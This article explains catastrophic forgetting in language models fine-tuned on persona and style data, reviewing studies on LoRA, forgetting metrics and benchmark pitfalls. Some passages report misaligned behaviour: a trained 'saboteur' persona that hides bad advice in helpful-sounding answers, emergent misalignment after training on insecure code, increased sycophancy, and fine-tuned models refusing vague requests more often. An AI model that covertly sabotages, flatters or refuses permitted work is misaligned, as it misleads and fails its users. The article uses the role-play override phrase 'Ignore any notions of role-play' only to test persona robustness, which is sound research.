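# Catastrophic forgetting when language models are fine-tuned on persona and style data

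## What persona and style fine-tuning changes in a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, then on examples of helpful conversation to make a general assistant. Fine-tuning trains this model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In persona fine-tuning, the examples show a character, role or personality, such as a sarcastic assistant or a ship's captain. In style fine-tuning, developers use examples to change the model's tone or manner of speech, and intend to leave the content unchanged.

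A model has only one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Teaching it to talk like a ship's captain changes the same weights it uses for arithmetic, Python and geography, which raises the question of whether it gets worse at these skills, and by how much.

Researchers use these terms differently. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) use "role-play" for a model taking on the identity of a particular person or job, and "persona training" for a model changing its manner while remaining an AI assistant. They trained five models to be warmer, which is style fine-tuning in the terms above.

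### Why developers do not simply use a prompt

A simple way to give a model a persona is to request it in the system prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared this with fine-tuning, using three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and remorseful ones. To test whether the personas would persist, they added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 user prompts, and a classifier judged which persona, if any, the answers still showed. The prompted models often reverted to the generic helpful assistant, while the trained models kept their personas better on average.

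Maiya and colleagues also had a judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, compare the answers for coherence. It preferred the trained persona over the prompted one in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 57% for Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma result has a standard error of 6 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The judge may have favored the trained models in all three cases, because they had learned to imitate its own answers, so the robustness result is the better reason to train a persona into a model.

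### One answer, rewritten

Style data are usually made by rewriting ordinary conversations. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 answers, from logs that ChatGPT users had donated, and had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in a warmer tone. Their instructions, printed in the preprint, told GPT-4o to preserve all facts, copy code blocks and equations exactly, add little length, show empathy, offer reassurance and say "we". *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses simpler one-line prompts, such as "Rewrite this response in a poetic and artistic style".

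Suppose a user asks why pasta takes so long to cook in a mountain hut. An invented set of training answers might look like this:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Original | Air pressure is lower at altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature. Cook the pasta a few minutes longer. |
| Warm tone | How frustrating when you're hungry after a long climb! Air pressure is lower up there, so water boils at a lower temperature. Let's give that pasta a few more minutes. |
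| Ship's captain | Arr, the air sits light on them peaks, so yer water boils cooler than at sea. Leave the pasta in the pot a few minutes more, sailor. |

The physics is the same in all three rows. If a model is trained on thousands of answers like the second or third and later gets physics wrong, it did not learn the error directly from those answers.

### What the training rewards

The standard method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the example answers token by token. Call the question $x$ and the tokens of the answer $y_1$ to $y_T$. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The target, as *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) spells out, is probability 1 on the token that stands in the example and 0 on all the others. The loss, the number that training tries to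 make small, adds up the misses:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$.

As an example, we can assign made-up probabilities to words in the warm answer above. If the starting model (the model before this fine-tuning) gives "How" a 1% chance of being the first word, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. Later, after "so water boils at a", the model may give "lower" a 95% chance, and that token adds only 0.05. Most of the loss comes from words to which the starting model gives a low probability, and in style data those are mainly the words that express the style.

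Training then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. The learning rate $\eta$ controls how far the weights move. Ibrahim and colleagues set it to 0.00001 for their four open models. Practical optimisers rescale the gradient and average it over a batch of examples, but the principle is the same. An epoch is one complete pass through the examples.

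The loss covers only the tokens of the example answers, so nothing in it protects the model's abilities in mathematics and code or its knowledge of facts. If the step that makes "How frustrating" more likely also makes the model worse at long division, the loss on the pasta answer does not rise, and no later step has to repair the division. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises the objective for treating every token alike, whatever the model already knows.

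*MixSD* (2026) defines forgetting as the rise in a "reference loss" after fine-tuning. This loss has the same formula as the SFT loss but is computed on text sampled from the starting model. Ordinary SFT neither computes nor minimises it.

The training examples can make up for some of this. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from factual, creative, technical, advice-seeking and other conversations, so their warm dataset includes technical answers, with any code left unchanged. The model therefore gets some practice at reproducing code while it learns the tone, which it would not get from a dataset of only consoling chat. A skill that the dataset doesn't exercise may not degrade at all, and experiments are needed to measure how often such skills do and how badly.

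### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, every weight of the model may change. Many developers use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and trains an addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is a $d$ by $r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r$ by $k$ matrix. The inner dimension $r$, called the rank, is small. This limits how complicated the change can be, because the output of $BA$ depends on at most $r$ independent directions in its input. $B$ is zero when training begins, so the model is initially identical to the starting model.

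The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that dividing $\alpha$ by the rank $r$ makes the size of the change depend mainly on $\alpha$ and much less on $r$. Ibrahim and colleagues used a rank of 8 with an $\alpha$ of 16, and Maiya and colleagues used a rank of 64 with an $\alpha$ of 128, so both multiplied $BA$ by 2.

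A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 values, and full fine-tuning may change every one. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 values each, for a total of 131,072 trained values, or 0.8% of the number in the full matrix. The share is 0.4% at rank 8 and 3.1% at rank 64.

Storage also matters to anyone who serves many characters. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred small LoRA adapters would need about 354 gigabytes. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a single server can also keep many adapters in memory and handle requests for several of them at once.

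LoRA leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged, but the model computes with $W'$, which includes the addition. The addition acts on every input, maths problems as well as requests for comfort, so freezing $W$ does not guarantee that the model keeps its skills. It does guarantee that the change can be undone, because subtracting the addition restores the starting model. Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning while the addition is in place has to be tested by experiment.

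### Catastrophic forgetting and the tests that reveal it

Catastrophic forgetting is a decline in a skill the model already had, caused by training on something else. The word "catastrophic" comes from older research, and the term is used for losses of any size, from a drop of one or two percentage points to a collapse.

A fall shows up only on a test that calls for the skill. Six tests recur in this field:

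| Test | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems, answered in free text |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions written from a description and checked by running them |
| TriviaQA | Short factual answers to trivia questions |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers to questions that invite a common falsehood |
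| IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) traces the idea of catastrophic forgetting to McCloskey and Cohen, who in 1989 described "catastrophic interference" in small networks that learned one thing after another. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) were among the first to look for it in generative language models. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, they trained models on five tasks in a row, one of them empathetic dialogue, and the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ fell from 33.1% to 25.6% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B fell from 40.5% on the same test to 33.5% or 23.3%, depending on which of two non-persona datasets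 it was trained on next.

Those models had little knowledge to lose. Newer models score far higher before fine-tuning and still forget, but the losses vary by model and test. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned several on 19,000 worked maths answers, which again are not persona data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost only 0.6 points on MMLU and 1.5 on IFEval, but 10.7 on CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what a pronoun refers to. GLM4-9B lost 12.9 points on MMLU and almost nothing on CLUEWSC. Testing on MMLU alone would have missed Qwen's loss on CLUEWSC.

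### Measuring how far a model has moved

Because no one can test every skill, researchers would like a single number for how far fine-tuning has carried a model from where it began. The usual choice is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens lies from another. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi$ for the fine-tuned one, it sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

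$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{v} \pi_0(v) \log \frac{\pi_0(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

The KL divergence between two identical distributions is zero. If the starting model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens and the fine-tuned model splits it 50 to 50, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry and tool use, not persona data. The further a version had moved from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task alone, the more it had lost on unrelated tests. A curve fitted to the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes a figure of 96%, which comes from a toy image classifier. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which also used non-persona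 data, found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, which in a straight-line fit would account for about 27% of the variation. In some of its comparisons, more divergence did not bring more forgetting. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning of forgetting, but a poor substitute for testing the skills.

Style data also makes divergence harder to interpret. A model that has learned a warm tone has to diverge from its starting model on the training questions, because the training was meant to change its wording. High divergence on those questions may mean only that the training worked.

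Developers can also add the divergence to the loss as a penalty, which provides some of the protection that plain SFT lacks. Maiya and colleagues did this for stability in the first stage of their character training, which teaches the model to prefer in-character answers over its default ones. The penalty discourages drift on the prompts in the persona dataset, but it does not directly limit drift on prompts outside the dataset, such as an unrelated maths problem.

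## How a lost skill is measured, and what can be mistaken for one

To measure a lost skill, researchers give a model the same test before and after fine-tuning and subtract one score from the other. The difference doesn't show which answers changed, whether a second run would give the same number, or whether the grader could read the new answers. It also doesn't show whether the persona caused the drop, since training on the same conversations without a persona might have lowered the score too.

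### Questions lost and questions gained

A model can score 60% before and after fine-tuning and still have lost a tenth of the test, if it gained another tenth. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that these changes should not cancel out, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They count them separately. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Over $N$ questions,

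$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\} \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

Forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but gets wrong afterwards. "Backward transfer", $BT$, is the share it got wrong before but now answers correctly. The change in score is $BT - F$. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), for example, a Qwen-2-7B model's score on a maths test fell from 46.2% to 39.7% after fine-tuning on maths data (not persona data). It lost 9.1% of the questions, so it must have gained about 2.6%.

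Guessing inflates both counts. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the questions right, and a different quarter next time. About 19% of the questions would then look forgotten. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among the $k$ options. Under that assumption a model with accuracy $\bar a$ owes $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of its score to luck. The false losses to expect are the lucky share before training times the share of wrong answers after it:

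$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}) \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

Suppose accuracy drops from 80% to 70% on a four-option test and the model gains no new questions. Then $F$ is 10%, $F_{\text{chance}}$ is 2%, and 8% remains. (Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for this case, which does not follow from their formula.)

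The same assumption limits how far forgetting can lower accuracy, because a model can lose only the answers it wasn't guessing. The share of questions it answers without guessing is $(k\bar a - 1)/(k-1)$. By that formula, the share for the BLOOMZ model of Luo and colleagues fell from 10.8% to 0.8% on MMLU, so its 7.5-point drop in accuracy was close to the largest possible.

Real models don't guess evenly among the options, since they may favor one letter or rule out a bad option. As a check, Harmon and colleagues also counted only answers that stayed the same across repeated runs, and the two measures correlated highly.

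They applied the method to nearly 30 public models, none of which was a persona model, and compared each with its predecessor in training. After instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, Qwen2.5 7B lost 8.2% of the questions and gained 11.0%. The average alone would show only a small improvement. In mathematics the model lost 4.2% and gained 19.0%. In "culture" it lost 16.5% and gained 5.2%, but that category has only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations.

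Persona datasets are usually small, so the closest comparison is with models that had light further training on worked reasoning. One of these, s1.1 7B, lost 7.7% and gained 9.1%, and the 32B version lost 3.9% and gained 6.2%. Heavy training on a narrow subject did far more damage. An 8B model trained on mathematics lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%. Harmon and colleagues call any loss below 10% "low", but that threshold is lenient when the model has lost facts someone may need.

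### Could the fall be chance?

A test is a sample of the questions someone might have asked, and a different sample would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For a score $p$ on $n$ right-or-wrong questions, and for the difference between two such scores,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{pre}}^2 + SE_{\text{post}}^2}$$

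The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary ChatGPT conversations without changing their tone. Two of their results make a useful pair:

| Test | Questions | Before | After | Fall | Standard error | 95% interval for the fall |
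|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 164 | 76% | 63% | 13 points | 5.0 points | 3 to 23 points |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 500 | 54% | 49% | 5 points | 3.2 points | −1 to 11 points |

If training had changed nothing, a gap as large as the one on HumanEval would turn up about once in a hundred tries. The TriviaQA gap would turn up about once in nine, so it could easily be chance. The HumanEval result also needs some caution, because Shi and colleagues ran 11 tests on three models, and among 33 comparisons one or two will usually pass the 5% threshold by luck. Two sister models, trained on rewritten versions of the same conversations, also fell on HumanEval, to 63% and 64%, but all three comparisons use the same score for the starting model, so one lucky run by that model would produce all three falls.

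These formulas treat the two scores as if they came from separate exams. Both models answered the same questions, and they mostly find the same ones hard, so much of the luck of the draw cancels when a researcher compares them question by question. For right-or-wrong scores, Miller's paired formula depends only on the questions that flipped:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{F + BT - (BT-F)^2}{n}}$$

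The standard error of the 5-point fall on 500 trivia questions depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If, for example, 7% of the answers went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the standard error is 1.3 points and the fall is almost certainly real. If 20% went from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right, the standard error is 2.6 points and the fall is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published averages are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish the answers to individual questions.

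Asking each question several times also helps, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that for models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to be convincing, and a paired one needs about 8. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Many of the losses reported after fine-tuning are of that size.

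### False losses that a persona invites

Statistics can show that a score really fell, but the skill behind it may be intact.

A change in answer format can be mistaken for a change in skill, because many tests rely on a small program that searches the model's text for an answer and compares it with the key. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect in models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, not on persona data. On 500 science questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points when the program looked only inside a LaTeX answer box, but 9.8 points when it also accepted answers stated in the text of the same outputs. The trained model had learned to put its answers in the box. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from format, though for one 32-billion-parameter pair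 almost none did.

Persona training could produce the same error in reverse. Asked for the capital of Australia, the starting model writes "Canberra". The model trained to speak as a ship's captain writes "Canberra, ye landlubber, and a long way from any sea", and a grader that demands an exact match marks it wrong. Similarly, a program looking for 27 will miss "seven-and-twenty doubloons". An easy remedy is to keep the outputs and have a second program or another language model check them again. Harmon and colleagues did this after finding that some coding models had put correct answers inside print statements. The measured losses of their worst outlier shrank, but the general trends remained. A format failure is still a real fault if other software has to read the answers, but it is a different fault from not knowing the answer.

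Short answers are harder to judge because models solve many problems by writing out the steps, and a terse character writes fewer of them. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on two sets of answers to the same 100,000 conversations. One set came from a model with no instructions about style, and the other from a model that saw a description of the user's background and way of writing. The median reply was 497 words after training on the first set and 195 after training on the second. Benchmark scores were still comparable, so shorter chat replies need not mean lower scores.

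The fine-tuned model in *Synthesis by Design* scored 6.5 points lower than its starting model and wrote shorter solutions. The paper attributes the fall to forgotten knowledge, partly because 9.1% of questions went from right to wrong, which is more than the net fall. That argument doesn't work, because the share of questions lost can never be smaller than the net fall. Shorter working might explain the result just as well. A prompt that demands full working would help to separate the two explanations. If the score recovers, the model still has the skill and fine-tuning changed how it writes solutions.

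A model may fail a skill test because its developers trained it to act ignorant. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, trained separate copies of LLaMA 7B to be Beethoven, Cleopatra, Spartacus and six others, each on roughly 1,400 to 2,200 invented scenes. They worried that an ancient Roman who writes Python would not be believable, so they added a few "protective" scenes in which someone keeps asking the character about things it could not know and the character reacts with confusion. The trained models reacted the same way to new questions of this kind. Their Spartacus would do very badly on a coding test, as the developers intended. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model credit for consistency only if its reply contains no knowledge from outside the character's world. GPT-4o scored poorly on this measure because it often answered questions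 that required such knowledge.

A model that feigns ignorance in character may also have lost some knowledge. Shao and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs and deliberately let the models overfit, which could erase knowledge. A wrong answer from the model playing Spartacus looks the same whether the ignorance is feigned or real. Telling the model to drop the character is one way to find out, and light retraining, which a later section covers, is another.

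The starting score can also mislead. In the tests of Shi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 39% of the GSM8K maths problems under a minimal prompt. A longer prompt, written to make the model warm, raised this to 64.6% without any training, probably because the extra detail encouraged it to reason. The same prompt halved its score on a medical reasoning test, from 43.4% to 21.7%. Since a change of prompt can move a score by more than 20 points in either direction, a fall of 14 points under one poor prompt is weak evidence that the model has become worse at arithmetic. A low starting score can also hide a loss, because fine-tuning may teach the model to show its working, which can raise the score even as its skill declines.

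### When the benchmarks hold and the behavior changes

The opposite mistake is to conclude from steady scores that nothing else has changed. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built a test suite to detect such changes, using about 19,300 items from 28 existing benchmarks. They sort the measurements into what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They fine-tuned seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data, again not persona data.

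One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal text looked untouched by the usual standards, with MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) up 0.4% and IFEval up 0.7%. Its multilingual robustness had fallen by 16.4%. These are relative changes, so a drop from 50% to 45% counts as −10%. By model family, SFT on the legal data produced these averages:

| What changed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
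| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Coverage of the information an answer needs | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting such as bullets and tables | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Following explicit instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Llama and Gemma also refused more often when a request left out some detail, with compliance falling by 17.5% and 54.9% respectively. Their ability to keep track of a conversation over several turns fell by 16.6% and 10.2%. Under matched conditions, the average drop was 12.66% with SFT but 2.71% with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

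A persona study cannot use this whole scorecard unchanged, because someone who trains a model to talk like a terse sea captain wants shorter answers and fewer bullet points, and would count the largest numbers in the table as successes. Thede and colleagues accept that whether some drift is a problem depends on the application. But hardly anyone wants the captain to leave out half the answer, refuse vague questions or forget what the user said two turns ago, and MMLU would not detect any of these faults.

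*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) checks capability more carefully than most papers do. It covers four models whose answers to a questionnaire shifted after fine-tuning on insecure code. Each model answered the same 228 MMLU questions ten times, with malformed answers scored as wrong, and the comparison was paired. None showed a detectable loss. Two had estimated changes of about −2.3 points, with 95% intervals that included zero. But intervals centered on −2.3 that include zero also extend to about −4.6, so the check can't rule out a loss that many developers would care about.

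### The controls a persona study needs

The most important check is a neutral control, a second model trained on the same conversations with the same settings but without the persona or style. Shi and colleagues used the original answers for this, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a cold rewrite. Without such a control, researchers can't tell whether the persona caused a loss or whether any training on that data would have. The control should also write answers of similar length. Otherwise the effects of length and style can't be separated, as in the result of Doan and colleagues, where one version wrote two and a half times as much as the other.

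Researchers should also train each version several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training examples. Thede and colleagues repeated their evaluations at least three times, as did Harmon and colleagues. Repeating an evaluation averages out variation in a model's answers, but it cannot show whether a second training run would have lost the same skills.

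*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two further safeguards that would also work well in studies of forgetting. The first is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Any "forgetting" it finds is noise, and a real loss should be larger than that. The second is to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. A study can then show that training on a persona lowers a score by less than, say, two points, which is a stronger result than failing to detect a loss.

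The tests should include both multiple-choice and free-form questions. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D instead of grading its prose, so a captain persona's way of speaking is unlikely to affect the score. Free-form maths and coding problems test the skills that users rely on, but all the format and length problems described above can affect their scores. If the free-form scores fall and the multiple-choice scores hold, researchers should read the answers before concluding that the model has forgotten anything.

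## What role-playing and character training cost on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests

Four research groups trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters as characters or role-players and then gave them general tests. On MMLU, most of these models lost between zero and four points. One group tested four models on competition mathematics, and three of them lost 4 to 12 points. The largest losses, up to 19 points, occurred with a character whose training data included false answers. None of the four groups ran a coding test.

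### Three characters on five tests

Maiya and colleagues tested three of their 11 personas. *Flourishing* is a candid assistant that puts humanity's well-being first, *loving* is a gentle assistant that validates feelings, and *misalignment* is a saboteur that hides bad advice in helpful-sounding answers. The preference stage used in-character answers written by GLM 4.5 Air. Each model then trained for one epoch on 12,000 transcripts it had generated by describing its character or talking with a copy of itself.

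All five tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers scored them from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers, not from text it generated. Besides TruthfulQA and MMLU, they used WinoGrande (which noun a pronoun refers to), HellaSwag (the most plausible continuation of a passage) and ARC Challenge (school science). The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points.

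| Model | Persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| | Loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| | Misalignment | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| | Loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| | Misalignment | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
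| Gemma 3 4B | Flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| | Loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| | Misalignment | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

The misalignment persona lowered scores by far the most. With it, Llama fell from 59.2% to 41.9% on ARC and from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU. It lost only about 4 points each on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which depend less on recalling facts.

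Maiya and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only this persona caused notable falls. Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA with each of the two benign personas, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. Llama's scores fell in all ten of its benign comparisons. The 30 benign comparisons average a gain of 0.2 points only because Qwen's and Gemma's gains on WinoGrande and HellaSwag offset the losses.

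The printed standard error for Llama's MMLU score is 3.3 points, which would make its smaller falls on that test indistinguishable from chance. But the formula in the previous section gives an error of 0.4 points for MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. A single subject with about 200 questions would have an error of 3.3 points, so the printed figure may be an average over subjects. If it is, Llama's 3.3-point fall with the flourishing persona is small but real.

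The oddest result is that Qwen's WinoGrande score rose by 8 to 11 points with every persona, even though training a model to act as a saboteur has no obvious connection to resolving pronouns. Something common to all three training runs probably raised the score. A shared cause may also explain why TruthfulQA scores fell with the two benign personas, since both lost about the same amount even though the flourishing persona is supposed to tell hard truths and the loving one to offer reassurance.

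### An average that hides a fall in mathematics

In *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to play any of about 10,200 invented people, each with a written profile. One is a front-end web developer who loves JavaScript and cannot give in-depth advice on databases. In the training conversations, the model answers in the role's voice and declines questions beyond the role's knowledge. Lu and colleagues used full fine-tuning for one epoch and report the median of three runs with different seeds.

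They started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and also tested role-playing models released by other developers, including Peach-9B-Roleplay, built on Yi-1.5-9B, and Humanish-Llama-3.1-8B, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows each model's change from its own starting model, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama (RoleMRC) | Qwen (RoleMRC) | Peach | Humanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | +7.2 | −0.2 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
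| MATH (competition maths) | −5.0 | −4.1 | −11.6 | −0.7 |
| MMLU | −4.0 | −0.6 | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | −3.6 | −1.4 | −2.7 | +3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | +6.5 | −1.2 | −5.5 | +1.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +7.1 | −0.2 | −1.6 | +8.9 |
| PiQA (everyday physics) | +0.9 | −0.6 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 | +1.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +25.4 | +4.6 | +7.9 | −2.5 |
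| Average | +4.1 | −0.3 | −2.5 | +0.7 |

Going by the averages, Lu and colleagues conclude that every role-playing model except Peach kept its general abilities. The individual rows are less reassuring.

More than two-thirds of Llama's average gain comes from IFEval, an instruction-following test, where its score rose from 16.7% to 42.1%. The starting model was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and half of the 80,000 SFT examples were ordinary instructions without role-playing. Learning to follow instructions raised the average and hid losses on other tests. A model already trained as an assistant would gain much less from this.

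MATH scores fell in all four models, and in three of them the drop was far larger than chance would explain on a test of 5,000 problems. Llama fell from 17.8% to 12.8%, a net loss of more than a quarter of its correct answers, and Peach fell from 30.0% to 18.4%, a net loss of well over a third. Training on short answers might account for some of this, because answers in the RoleMRC training mix average only 67 words and competition problems often need longer working. However, the prompts included four worked examples, which should have encouraged the models to write out their steps.

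The GPQA scores are weak evidence about the models' scientific knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet all four models scored between 12% and 22%, before and after training. Scores that far below chance suggest that the grader often failed to find a usable answer. This matters most for Humanish, whose largest gain, 8.9 points, was on GPQA. Without GPQA, its average change is −0.3 instead of +0.7.

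Humanish also comes closest to what most developers do, because it began as a finished assistant. Its GSM8K score fell from 77.4% to 71.7%, a drop of more than three standard errors. Its MATH score barely changed, so the loss did not extend to mathematics in general. Lu and colleagues did not train Humanish or Peach and do not describe how either was trained, so it is hard to say why the two models' losses differed so much.

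A weak starting model can hide forgetting, as with CharacterGLM-6B. Lu and colleagues count it among the models that kept their abilities, but it scored 24.6% on MMLU and its starting model scored 24.3%. Both scores are at the level of guessing, so the test could not have detected a loss of knowledge.

The RoleMRC version of Llama, which was trained from a raw text predictor, scored 12.8% on MATH and 56.2% on GSM8K, while Meta's own assistant version of the same Llama scored 34.1% and 77.4%. A user choosing between the two would notice this gap, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't show it. None of the gap is forgetting, since the starting model never had the higher scores.

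Across these two studies, Llama 3.1 8B lost more on MMLU than Qwen 2.5 7B. Thede and colleagues found a similar pattern after training on legal data, with the Llama models declining in knowledge, mathematics and code while the Qwen models held steady. Since the pattern also appears without persona data, it may depend more on the model family than on the training.

### A large change of character with small changes in score

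Small losses might simply mean that the training had little effect. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a good check on this because it also measured how far the character's decisions changed.

Lai and colleagues' training data consist of dilemmas that set a role's values against an ethical norm. In a typical one, a community leader whose declared value is personal gain can either protect fairness in the neighborhood or give in to an influential resident who could help her career. The SFT answers always follow the role's values. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these answers for one epoch with rank-16 LoRA.

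Before training, Qwen chose the role's side in 6% to 15% of dilemmas, depending on the type of role. Afterwards it did so in 80% to 89%. Its general scores hardly moved:

| Test | Before | After SFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.8% | 90.0% | +0.3 |
| MMLU | 71.5% | 70.6% | −1.0 |
| GPQA | 31.9% | 31.3% | −0.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.6% | 62.6% | −3.1 |

The fall on TruthfulQA is the largest, but the test has only 817 questions, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points. A second version of Qwen, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lost 3.2 points, but this adds little independent evidence because both falls are measured from the same starting score. Still, Maiya and colleagues also found falls in Qwen, and theirs were larger.

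Llama's decisions changed less, with the share siding with the role rising from 9–24% to 55–71%. It kept its GSM8K score and lost 2.5 points on GPQA, which is within the sampling error. Its small MMLU gain is best ignored. The gain probably reflects how the graders extracted answers, because the starting model scored only 34.2%, while Lu and colleagues measured 68.1% for the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

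These results show that a model can learn a very different way of making decisions while losing almost no ability in grade-school mathematics, but they don't show this for a persona that is always present. Each training prompt in RoleCDE contains a role profile and a scenario, so the model can easily distinguish a dilemma from a maths problem and may have learned to change only its answers to dilemmas. RoleMRC also puts character profiles in the prompt. General tests normally include no such profile, so they test these models out of character. Maiya and colleagues trained personas that need no prompt, so their work is a more direct test of a permanent character.

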